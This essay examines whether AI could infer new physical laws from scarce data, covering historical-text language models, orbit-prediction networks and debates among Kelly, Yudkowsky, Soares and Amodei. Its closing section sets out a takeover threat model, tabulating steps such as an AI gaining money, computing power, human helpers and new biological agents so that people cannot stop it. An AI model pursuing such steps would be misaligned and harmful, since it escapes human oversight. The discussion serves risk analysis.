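Kelvin proposed in the 1860s that atoms were vortices. With enough computing power, a careful Bayesian could have concluded from the spectra already measured that this was probably wrong. But those spectra would not have led even a perfect reasoner very directly to the real structure of the atom, so the Bayesian would have had to leave open what atoms were. Physicists discovered the electron only in 1897, and the nucleus only in 1911, when they had begun to fire fast particles at thin sheets of metal.

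Eddington's method was at fault, but his goal of deriving the fine-structure constant may also have been out of reach. In an effective field theory, the constant is one of the quantities that absorb the effects of whatever happens at shorter distances, so measuring it more precisely doesn't show where its value comes from.

The best example is Einstein's search for a unified theory. In 1950 the largest accelerators reached a few hundred million electronvolts, while the particles that would reveal how electromagnetism and the weak force are related have masses of 80 to 91 billion electronvolts. A superintelligence with all the physics published by then could have avoided Einstein's mistake of ignoring quantum mechanics and the nuclear forces, and it might have listed the correct theory among many others. It would still have needed new experiments to find out which was true.

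## What laws have machines found when given old or limited data?

Researchers have begun small experiments to see what existing AI can discover from the physics of an earlier time, though they can't yet run such tests on a superintelligence. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model (a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text) on nothing later than 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis thinks this would be a good test for general intelligence. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, draws on an article in *Nature* to describe the first attempts, and concludes that AI is still some way from a breakthrough like Einstein's.

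### What a pass would show

Some researchers want a more formal procedure, which they call the Einstein Test. A committee of experts would choose a historical breakthrough and assemble the knowledge that came before it. The machine could then request experimental results, and a team would supply any that scientists of the period had or could have obtained. The machine would pass if its answer was formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

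A machine that can order new measurements is doing ordinary science, so this version has little bearing on inference from sparse data. Hassabis's version is more relevant because the machine has only the existing record. But a library of 1911 contains nearly all the laws and measurements that Einstein relied on, so passing the test would still leave it unclear what the same machine could do with three frames of an apple.

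A complete library of 1911 would also contain part of the answer. Einstein had the idea that acceleration mimics gravity in 1907 and published it in the review of relativity he was writing at the time. The machine would therefore mainly have to find the curved geometry and the field equations.

### Models trained on old books

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running the test. He trained a model called GPT-1900 on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1900, which excludes special relativity and quantum theory. He then trained it further on old physics texts and rewarded it for reasoning about results that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. His notes on one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, record a score of 0.58 on his physics test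 and list a later version as the best.

Hla described to the model the photoelectric effect and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a closed elevator who cannot tell gravity from acceleration. According to Zhang, the model occasionally produced something interesting. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it did not develop the idea, and most of its answers were failures that imitated the phrasing of old physics books.

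The near miss is weak evidence of discovery. Nineteenth-century books often discuss Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so a model that repeats its training text will sometimes produce something similar. Hla had also told the model which observation to think about. The photoelectric effect was one puzzle among many in 1900, and singling out one puzzle from a thousand gives about ten bits of information. The elevator is a much bigger hint, because it contains the idea that led Einstein from special relativity to gravity.

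The failures are also weak evidence, because the model was so limited. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several historical models on two sets of multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Training text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | 37% | 24% |
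| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 43% | 28% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | modern text | 77% | 52% |

GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the harder questions, so it isn't surprising that it didn't find quantum theory. The modern wording of the questions probably puts models trained on old text at a disadvantage, but Qwen3-4B, a modern model of about the same size, got more than twice as many right.

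Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM themselves, mainly as a tool for historians and other researchers. Nearly 98 per cent of its training text comes from books in Harvard's library. The only collection devoted to scientific papers, from the Royal Society, makes up about an eighth of one per cent.

Talkie is the largest of the three. In *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine, Duvenaud and Radford suggest asking such models for ideas that people had only after the cut-off, such as Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers or Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent. Talkie can't take the 1911 test, because its training text runs to the end of 1930, fifteen years after general relativity. Levine and colleagues instead tested it on Python programming, which it could not have read about. They showed it a few example programs and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. All its correct programs were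 single lines or small changes to the examples. In the best one, it changed a plus sign to a minus sign, which turned a program that encodes a message by shifting letters into one that decodes it.

That is a modest achievement, but scores on the programming test rose slowly as Levine and colleagues trained larger models. Further progress depends on how much old text exists. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Less text survives from before 1911, and the scans are poor. Models trained on old texts transcribed by standard software learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

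The models that have proved famous theorems in 2026 trained on far more text than people wrote before 1911. So when a historical model fails, the cause could always be a shortage of text rather than a limit on what the knowledge of 1911 implies. A success would be much more informative, provided that no later knowledge got into the training text.

### How later knowledge gets in

Text written after a cutoff date is hard to keep out of a model's training data. Libraries sometimes misdate books, and old books may contain a modern editor's introduction or footnotes, or modern stamps and catalogue numbers. Levine and colleagues wrote a program to detect anachronistic phrases and discarded the documents it flagged. An early version of Talkie nevertheless named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and described his New Deal laws. The larger version can give some information about the Second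 World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Hla acknowledges in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that his standard base model was trained on some data from after 1900, and for this version he started from another model trained only on earlier text.

Researchers can look for leaks by measuring how much a model is surprised by history. The measure is the number of bits per byte,

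−log₂(probability the model gives to the text) / (length of the text in bytes).

The surprise score is lower for text that a model rates as more probable. Levine and colleagues measured surprise on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* and found that it rose after 1930, especially for the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues measured it on 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The historical models had higher scores for events after their cut-offs, while a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, had about the same score for all periods. Luo and colleagues also asked the models questions about events, because a correct answer about something after the cut-off reveals that later information leaked into the training data.

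These checks can show that a model has learned little about later events, but even a small amount of later text could invalidate a test of discovery. If one token in a million of TypewriterLM's text came from a later period, that would be 54,000 tokens, about the length of a short book. A short book on relativity would ruin the 1911 test but hardly change the model's average surprise at events in the news.

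Training a model to answer questions can also let in modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues had a modern AI model, Claude, judge Talkie's answers, and they accept that this shaped Talkie's behaviour in anachronistic ways. Luo and colleagues were stricter, and trained on an answer only if every word in it appeared in an old source passage or in a short list of common words such as "the". Hla's rewards for physics reasoning are a harder case, because whoever designs a reward for explaining the photoelectric effect already knows the right explanation.

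A model trained on old text can also recognise more than it can produce. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions based on documents from 1831 to 1930. Talkie ranked first among the openly available models in the probability it gave to the authentic answers, but historical models could not compete with commercial ones at writing the answers themselves. A model trained on the physics of 1911 would face a harder version of this problem, since it might rate the right field equations as plausible and still never write them down.

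### A network that learned orbits but not gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems in which planets moved around a sun by Newton's laws. They recorded the positions of the bodies in each system as a sequence of 1,000 observations, at regular intervals of either a week or six months. They then trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict the next position in the sequence. The training data came to 20 billion tokens, so a shortage of data does not explain the network's failures.

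For solar systems that were not in its training data, the network's predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time. Johannes Kepler similarly described the planets' paths without knowing what force produced them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had also learned Newton's law of gravitation.

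Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network was tracking the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which in Newtonian mechanics determine everything that happens next. They made up 100 small data sets, in each of which the right answer was a simple function of those quantities, and trained the network a little further on each. For comparison, they gave the same tasks to a reference program that received the quantities directly. If the network had been tracking them all along, it should have generalised much as the reference program did. Instead, it often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

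Then they asked for the force of gravity itself. They gave the network 1 per cent of the true forces on the planets in our own solar system and had it predict the rest, which it did badly. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had it predict forces in five separate samples of further systems. To see what law the predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Newton's law says that the force *F* is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. The search found a different formula in every sample:

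| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) |

Three of these formulas do not contain the distance. Under the second formula, the force could never vary by more than a factor of two, however far the planet was from its sun. The same search applied to the reference program's predictions gave Newton's law every time.

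Two features of the design make the network's results in the table look worse than they should. The reference program received the planets' masses, but the network was given only positions. Because all bodies fall equally, a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so no reasoner could have worked out the exact force on an unfamiliar planet from its orbit. Symbolic regression also tends to produce strange formulas when the numbers are noisy, as Guimerà and Sales-Pardo found with a standard program, so the network probably doesn't contain five definite laws, and its errors may have no compact pattern.

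Neither feature explains the network's failure. A system that had learned Newton's law but had uncertain estimates of the masses would still have predicted a force that falls off with distance. In the test on our solar system, the network had some true forces to learn from, enough to calibrate each planet, but its predictions were still poor.

The same thing happened when Vafa and colleagues trained networks on 20 million games of the board game Othello, written as lists of moves. The move each network rated most probable was legal about 90 per cent of the time. Two lists of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that tracked the board would treat them alike on new tasks. On one measure of this, from zero to one, the type of network used for orbits scored 0.70 after training on the games and 0.71 without that training. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board,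 it often drew the wrong one but with the right set of legal moves, because it had learned just enough to predict the next move.

Solomonoff induction would behave differently on the same data because it favors short programs, and a very short program that includes Newton's law prints all the orbits. A trained network's biases come instead from its architecture and the way it learns. Here they led it away from the law despite ten million examples, though other biases would have led it closer. Vafa and colleagues note that Lemos and colleagues (2023) recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbits with a neural network after building Newton's laws of motion into its design.

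The experiment undermines the common inference that a machine that predicts well must have found the law. It doesn't show that orbits lack the information or that machines can't extract it, and the network was tiny by current standards. Unlike Descartes, who had principles but neglected the data, the network had plenty of data but nothing that served as a principle.

### Machines that search for formulas

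Other programs set out to find explicit laws, and these have done better. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) list several successes in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*. A program called AI Feynman recovered equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures when given their numerical values. Symbolic regression has also produced a new candidate formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures. In each case physicists had already narrowed the search by choosing which quantities the formula should relate, and the right answer was some combination of familiar operations.

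A machine that finds a known equation may only be remembering it. Two benchmarks from 2025 guard against this by changing the laws. NewtonBench has 324 problems in 12 areas of physics, most of them built by altering textbook laws. A language model can run virtual experiments before proposing a formula. The best models of the time found many of the simpler laws, but they did much worse on complicated systems and when the measurements were slightly noisy. Giving a strong model a tool for running code sometimes hurt its performance, because the model settled too early on a formula that fitted fairly well. Gravity-Bench uses simulated pairs of orbiting bodies, sometimes with altered gravity, and limits the number of observations an agent may make, which is close to the situation in the dispute about sparse data. Agents found it difficult to decide when to observe. Those agents are now well behind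 the best available, so the results are better evidence of what is hard about such tasks than of what AI can do today.

Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions, new equations, and new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as general relativity. They find AI discoveries of the first two kinds but none of the third. They also note that the most celebrated recent systems, such as those that predict protein shapes and weather, produce no equations, whereas the field's early programs produced formulas. AI has been moving from laws to predictions, roughly the reverse of the order in which physics developed. They blame incentives, since an accurate forecast is immediately useful.

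Shalyt and colleagues cite the 2026 results on the unit distance problem and the Jacobian conjecture as evidence that machines can be creative. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors, told *Nature* something similar. According to Zhang, he called the unit distance result a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced small new abstractions, though it mostly combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Shalyt and colleagues think the difficulty is choosing which ideas to pursue. "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space," they write, and good physicists have a sense of which ideas are worth years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they judge this, so AI systems have little to learn it from.

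### Was there too little data for induction?

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind uses general relativity to argue that large language models are "structurally incapable" of inventing a theory of that kind. He thinks they have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but lack abduction. The title comes from a diagram that Einstein drew in a 1952 letter to Maurice Solovine, in which a curved line jumps from sense experience up to the axioms of a theory, because no logical path connects them.

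His argument runs like this:

1. Before 1915 Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly. Its one known failure, Mercury's orbit, looked like the work of an unseen planet.
2. Induction improves a theory by reducing its errors. With almost no errors to reduce, it had no reason to leave Newton's theory.
3. Deduction could not supply the new axioms, because axioms are where deduction starts.
4. So Einstein must have used abduction. He imagined how it would feel to fall freely or to stand in an accelerating elevator, and inferred that gravity and acceleration are the same thing.
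5. Language models have only text and no physical experience to imagine with, so they can't do this.

The second step is true of a network that learns by gradually correcting its mistakes, but not of Bayesian induction, which judges a theory by its prior as well as its fit. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, so it needs a single universal "now", which special relativity rules out. A physicist of 1911 who tried to write one program for everything then known would have had to add a rule for switching between the two theories. A theory that removed the contradiction could have a higher prior because it was shorter overall, even if it predicted nothing new. Newton's theory also had to assume that a body's resistance to being pushed is exactly proportional to the pull of gravity on it, which follows automatically in general relativity.

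Zahavy anticipates this reply and objects that simplicity is often visible only afterwards, since the path to general relativity went through complicated and incorrect equations. He adds that a machine seeking short descriptions might have added a planet to Newton's theory instead of changing its geometry. He is probably right about the planet, since earlier calculations found that the evidence from Mercury favors general relativity over an adjustable unseen planet by only about six bits. But the rest of his objection is about how to find a theory, so it doesn't address the Bayesian claim, which is about how to rate one. A search that accepts only immediate improvements would get stuck at Newton's theory plus a planet. Levin search would not get stuck, but it would take far too long without a guide.

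Removing the contradiction was not enough to single out general relativity either. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that agrees with special relativity and makes all bodies fall alike. It is arguably simpler than Einstein's. But it implies that light passes the Sun without bending, and that Mercury's orbit should turn backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century instead of forwards by 43. By the formula for bits per measurement, Mercury's orbit gives about 70 bits of evidence for Einstein's theory over Nordström's, assuming no unseen planet affected it. Even the scarce data of 1911 could therefore help someone choose between the two theories once somebody had proposed both.

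The rest of Zahavy's argument concerns where proposals come from. Here he is closer to the Bayesian view than his title suggests, because he writes that Einstein relied on a "physical prior" to narrow the space of possible axioms. Levin search needs the same kind of guide. On this account, abduction is a search that draws candidates from a good prior, and it needs no separate kind of logic. Zahavy's argument then amounts to the claim that language models can't get that prior from text.

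Other researchers have questioned the claim. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) discusses Farmer's view that although much scientific abduction may need a body, recognising that two separately developed structures are the same does not. Einstein's identification of inertial with gravitational mass may be an example. If so, a machine could in principle have found it by comparing equations, without Einstein's elevator thought experiment.

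Zahavy also names ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a test of the purely logical part of abduction. The solver sees two to five pairs of coloured grids and must work out the hidden rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. He accepts that the examples are too few for statistical induction and that nobody states the rule, so the solver has to leap to the most plausible explanation. Chollet and colleagues (2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on a harder version of the puzzles. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Language models can therefore now infer a rule from a handful of examples, although these puzzles come from a far smaller hypothesis space than the laws of physics do, and their designers made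 sure that each has an answer.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tries to measure the leap itself. It splits the leap into four steps and tests only the first two. In each test problem, the usual way of extending a mathematical structure is ruled out and exactly one unusual way is right. Language models sometimes correctly overrode the usual answer. However, a person supplies the constraints that make the usual answer wrong, so the tests leave out the hardest part of Einstein's problem, which was deciding what constraints a theory of gravity should obey.

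Laboratory evidence points the same way but doesn't settle the question. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still under debate, because experimenters have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by an AI system called Co-Scientist. Those hypotheses concerned new facts within existing theories, but Zahavy's argument is about new axioms.

### Artificial worlds

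Zahavy would give machines a physical prior by letting them act in simulated environments, where they could cut the elevator's cable and see what happens. Shalyt and colleagues propose a system that works more directly on theories. An AI would suggest provisional axioms, such as a symmetry or a new kind of field, derive their consequences with algebra software, and revise the axioms whenever the consequences contradicted each other or the data. Contradictions would guide the search as prediction errors guide ordinary training. Zahavy said this kind of signal was missing in Einstein's case.

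Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing such a system on artificial worlds with hidden laws, as well as on reconstructions like the 1911 test. The laws of an artificial world appear in no book, so the model can't have read them, and researchers can use the strongest model available instead of one limited to surviving old text. They can also vary the number of observations and measure how success depends on it, which is the relationship in dispute. If machines found simple theories in these worlds but still found none in the real one, Shalyt and colleagues think the obstacle might be that the remaining laws of physics are too complicated or too hard to test.

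Success would also need to be interpreted carefully, because people who build an artificial world will usually give it laws that somebody could find, as Yudkowsky did in his story.

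## Does the case for danger from AI depend on inference from sparse data?

Developers train AI systems on textbooks and journals, so a real system doesn't have to work out physics from three frames of an apple. Many systems can also search databases, run simulations and analyse laboratory results. Claude Science, a research tool from Anthropic, connects the company's models to more than 60 scientific databases. The dispute over sparse data therefore matters for the danger from AI only if a dangerous system would need to learn something that this material leaves out.

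That depends on the task. A system might look for new fundamental laws, as Einstein did. It might search existing data for facts that people have recorded but not recognised. Or it might use known physical laws to design technology, such as a protein that sticks to a particular target.

The failures of a priori physics were mostly failures to find fundamental laws or constants. Eddington's mistakes, for example, gave no reason to doubt that engineers could design bridges. An AI could do great harm without discovering any new law, because viruses, computers and factories run on physics that people have understood for decades, and the laws we don't yet know hardly affect ordinary matter.

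Descartes's record does extend to other kinds of knowledge, though. In *A Discourse on Method* he hoped his approach would lead to medicine that could free people from countless illnesses, and perhaps even from the weakness of old age. In the same book he claimed that the heart beats because heat makes the blood expand as it enters. Nine years earlier, William Harvey had correctly argued from dissections and experiments that the heart pumps by contracting.

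### Kelly against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, also uses ageing as one of his main examples in *Thinkism*, which he published on his blog The Technium in September 2008, four months after "That Alien Message" appeared. Kelly imagines that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, and says that "not much" happens the next day. He is responding to a scenario in which the AI solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines.

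Kelly thinks this scenario confuses intelligence with work. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that thinking smartly enough about a problem will solve it. He argues that no AI could produce working fusion in a day by considering all past experiments on nuclear fission, or discover how cells age by reading everything scientists have written. It would need many new experiments, and those on living things take days, months or years because nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

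Kelly's two main examples, fusion and ageing, are hard for different reasons. Physicists have understood the basic fusion reactions since the 1930s, and much of the remaining difficulty lies in predicting how a very hot gas will behave in a particular machine. That is a design problem, so better calculation could replace some of the tests. Ageing depends on how evolution happened to build our bodies. The laws of physics allow a huge variety of organisms, so even a reasoner who knew those laws perfectly would need evidence about the ones that evolved. Kelly's argument is therefore stronger for ageing than for fusion, but even for ageing it doesn't show that little more can be learned from the existing literature.

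Kelly also accepts that a superintelligent AI would speed up science, and hopes the speedup would be significant. He denies only that discoveries would come instantly. Someone could agree with the whole essay and still expect a dangerous AI to acquire new technology within a few years.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Michael Anissimov, a writer on future technology, answered Kelly in *Think Twice* (2013). He separates how much data a conclusion requires from how fast someone can run experiments. On the amount of data, he points to inventions that arrived centuries after their parts were available. Ancient civilisations could have made hot-air balloons, but the first known flight was in 1783. Craftsmen were making lenses at least 2,700 years ago, long before anyone built a microscope. These examples support the claim that people overlook inventions they already have the materials to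 make. They are weaker evidence about inference from sparse data, since anyone with cloth and a fire could have experimented with balloons as often as they liked.

Anissimov also describes a portrait of Napoleon only six pixels by seven, which holds about 168 bits. Half the people in one study recognised it, but they already knew what Napoleon looked like. Picking one face out of 10,000 familiar ones takes only about 13 bits, and the viewers' memories supplied the other details. The example is a good model of an AI that has read the scientific literature, but not of a machine that begins with three frames of video.

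On the second question, he suggests that an AI could run experiments faster, use less material, run them in parallel and choose the most useful ones. He cites a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, with 23 billionths of a litre of each. These are real advantages for chemistry. He also suggests replacing weights dropped from the Leaning Tower of Pisa with a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber. A fall of ten millionths of a metre takes about a three-hundredth of the time of a one-metre fall. But if the experimenter wants to know whether gravity is stronger nearer the ground, the difference to detect shrinks with the square of the distance, so it becomes ten billion times smaller and only a far better instrument could detect it.

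One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Think Twice* accepted that superintelligence would matter a great deal, but expected the slowest parts of civilisation to hold the rest back. The commenter gave the example of the Large Hadron Collider, since particle accelerators improve far more slowly than computer chips.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take up the same difficulty in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they describe a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which the shopper spends on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains. The whole trip is only 2.5 times faster. In general,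 if thinking takes a share *f* of a project's time and becomes *k* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*).

With *f* at 90 per cent, even thinking 10,000 times faster makes the project just under ten times faster.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a good thinker can also shorten the work that isn't thinking. Earlier observations may already contain the answer, or a quicker test may be equally reliable. A thinker can combine several tests in one and separate the results afterwards, or build faster equipment. Their example is a single bacterium engineered to produce every drug the researcher wants, which would replace many separate orders to a laboratory.

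They also propose running many quick, unreliable tests in parallel. This fails when the tests share an error. For example, a thousand simulations of a cell that all leave out the same protein will all be wrong in the same way.

Their last suggestion is to skip the test and prepare for several outcomes. They say that GPS satellites carried one clock that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. In fact, the engineers launched a test satellite in 1977 with a relativistic correction that they could switch on from the ground. They ran its atomic clock for about 20 days without the correction, found that it gained almost exactly as much time as Einstein's theory predicted, and switched the correction on. This worked because there was one open question with two likely answers. A machine that depends on 20 independent yes-or-no facts faces about a million combinations, so ten good guesses may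 not include the right one. Its designer could build in 20 separate switches, but would first have to know which 20 facts were in doubt.

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity to argue that waiting for experiments need not delay science. They write that eight years passed before the theory was tested on new data, at the 1919 eclipse, and that the delay blocked no real progress. Only three and a half years passed between Einstein's publication of the final equations in November 1915 and the eclipse on 29 May 1919. Eight years is roughly right if the count starts in 1911, when Einstein first published a figure for the bending of starlight. But that figure was half the correct one, and good photographs of the 1914 eclipse could have exposed the error. An early test could therefore have helped during those eight years.

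Their argument is stronger for the years after 1915, when physicists could already use Mercury's orbit as evidence. But calling the theory clearly correct at that stage overstates the case, because an unseen planet could have explained the same orbit well.

### How much does extra intelligence add?

Neither side of this exchange puts a number on how far thinking can replace data. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala includes the question in his definition of intelligence, asking how much better than humans AI could become at using small amounts of sense data to learn which actions best serve its goals. He accepts that forecasting further ahead often takes exponentially more measurements and that errors in a model accumulate. But these limits on prediction don't imply that humans are close to them, and Sotala concludes that nobody can rule out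 AI gaining significant abilities in a fairly short time.

Sotala's review of human expertise, however, finds that people become experts by practising with good feedback. He reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, chess masters and physicists perform well, while clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and parole officers perform badly. Weather forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and soon find out whether they were right, while parole officers rarely get such clear results. If machines learn in a similar way, they should pull ahead of people first where feedback is quick. That matches what has happened so far, since most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where checking an answer is relatively fast, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, and the clearest case is mathematics.

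In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats intelligence as one input among several, including data, the speed of the outside world and the cooperation of human institutions. He uses the term "marginal returns to intelligence" for how much extra intelligence helps with a task when the other inputs stay fixed. Particle physics is his example of a shortage of data. Physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. On this point he agrees with Kelly.

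Amodei is much more hopeful about biology, where he expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. By the shopping formula, the gain would be tenfold if about a tenth of present research time could not be shortened. He also expects intelligence to find ways around the other limits over time, such as by inventing better instruments.

A critic from the other side could say that Amodei relies too much on how many experiments human scientists need. Protein design gives a rough measure of how much that number can fall. Anthropic had its models design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. The models could use up to 12,500 hours of computing on advanced chips in a 48-hour session, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, and they ran existing open-source design programs. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein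 Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40 per cent of the designs for one target worked in the laboratory, compared with 3.7 per cent for human entrants in an earlier competition.

At a success rate of 3.7 per cent, a researcher has to test about 80 independent designs to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. At 40 per cent, six are enough. The comparison is imperfect, because the entrants competed earlier and may have had less computing power, but this is still a large reduction in tests, and it came from better use of known science. Some testing is still needed, though. A laboratory can also test 80 designs side by side, so one round may take nearly as long with six as with 80. Better designs save time mainly when they reduce the number of rounds.

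### A new enzyme system in old data

Amodei's essay also gives an example of a discovery that could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a pattern of repeated DNA in bacteria, but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. In September 2026 his company, Anthropic, reported a find of the same general kind. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* describes an enzyme system in phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. According to the company, Claude found it with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

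Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, give the scientific account. A reverse transcriptase is an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The new system combines one with a partner gene and a row of repeated DNA units. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes the search:

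1. The researchers asked Claude to look for new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins.
2. Over 21.5 hours, 949 agent sessions collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes and scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins.
3. One agent, reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye".
4. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.
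5. The agents filed 19 reports, including this one, for people to review.

The data were plentiful. The pattern had been missed because nobody had the time to read the DNA, and the evidence for it was overwhelming once an agent did. Suppose the repeat is 30 letters long. DNA has four letters, so the chance that an unrelated stretch matches the repeat exactly is one in 4³⁰, and each copy after the first provides 60 bits of evidence. The shortest arrays have three copies and would provide 120 bits, far more than the 31 or so needed to allow for a search through 1.9 billion clusters.

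The repeats provide far less evidence about what the system does. Anthropic points out that only a handful of other systems share these features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a reason to investigate, but the sample is small, and the company chose which features to compare after seeing the new system. Human scientists at Anthropic then confirmed in the laboratory that cells read the array out as a set of distinct short RNAs, but they had not shown that the enzyme was active. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) noted that the function was still unknown in early October.

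There is also a dispute about who found the system first, and with how much help. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the array and the partner gene. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who worked at the University of Copenhagen, had studied the system for four years. He had often used Claude in that work and suspected that he had helped to train it, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that he called it "essentially the same finding" as his team's unpublished work. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that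 it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

A very small hint would have been enough to produce the find, so its value as evidence of unaided inference depends heavily on how much guidance there was. Picking out one of 3,564 candidate families takes about 12 bits of information, which a few well-chosen words could supply. The same problem arises with historical models when a small amount of later text gets into their training data.

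Defenders of powerful inference can still claim that Kelly was too pessimistic about what reading old results can achieve. Whether Claude or the Copenhagen team noticed the pattern first, it was in data that biologists had already collected. Feng Zhang of MIT, one of the pioneers of CRISPR gene editing, called the work an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biological discovery, according to the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Kelly can answer that the agents found a pattern in less than a day, but finding out what it is for will take experiments. The work supports neither side in the dispute over the falling apple, because nobody was trying to discover a law of nature and there were billions of records to search.

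### Which steps need little data, and which need faster tests?

The usual argument that AI is dangerous is that a system could far exceed human ability, have goals that conflict with ours, and gain enough power that people can't stop it. Scientific discovery matters mainly in the last step, and what discoveries the system would need, if any, depends on how it gains power.

| Possible step | What the AI would need | Would it need to infer a lot from sparse data? |
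|---|---|---|
| Obtain money, computing power and human helpers | Skill with software and people | No |
| Improve AI itself | Experiments that run on computers | No, faster experiments would do |
| Develop new biological agents or machines with ordinary testing | Known laws, existing data and laboratory tests | No, faster and better-chosen experiments would do |
| Make an unfamiliar device work the first time without tests | Accurate predictions about things nobody has measured | Yes |
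| Exploit unknown fundamental physics | New laws and the data to confirm them | Yes, but the argument doesn't require this step |

The scenario that Kelly mocks in his essay belongs in the fourth row. AI has largely solved protein folding, with the help of decades of measured structures. But the AI in the scenario also needs its proteins to assemble into a working machine on the first attempt, and Kelly's objection still applies to that step. Some of the facts that such a design depends on may not be in any database, and collecting them would take time. The AI would also have to carry out the tests somewhere in the physical world, and months of laboratory work would give people more chance to notice and stop it than two days and a delivery would.

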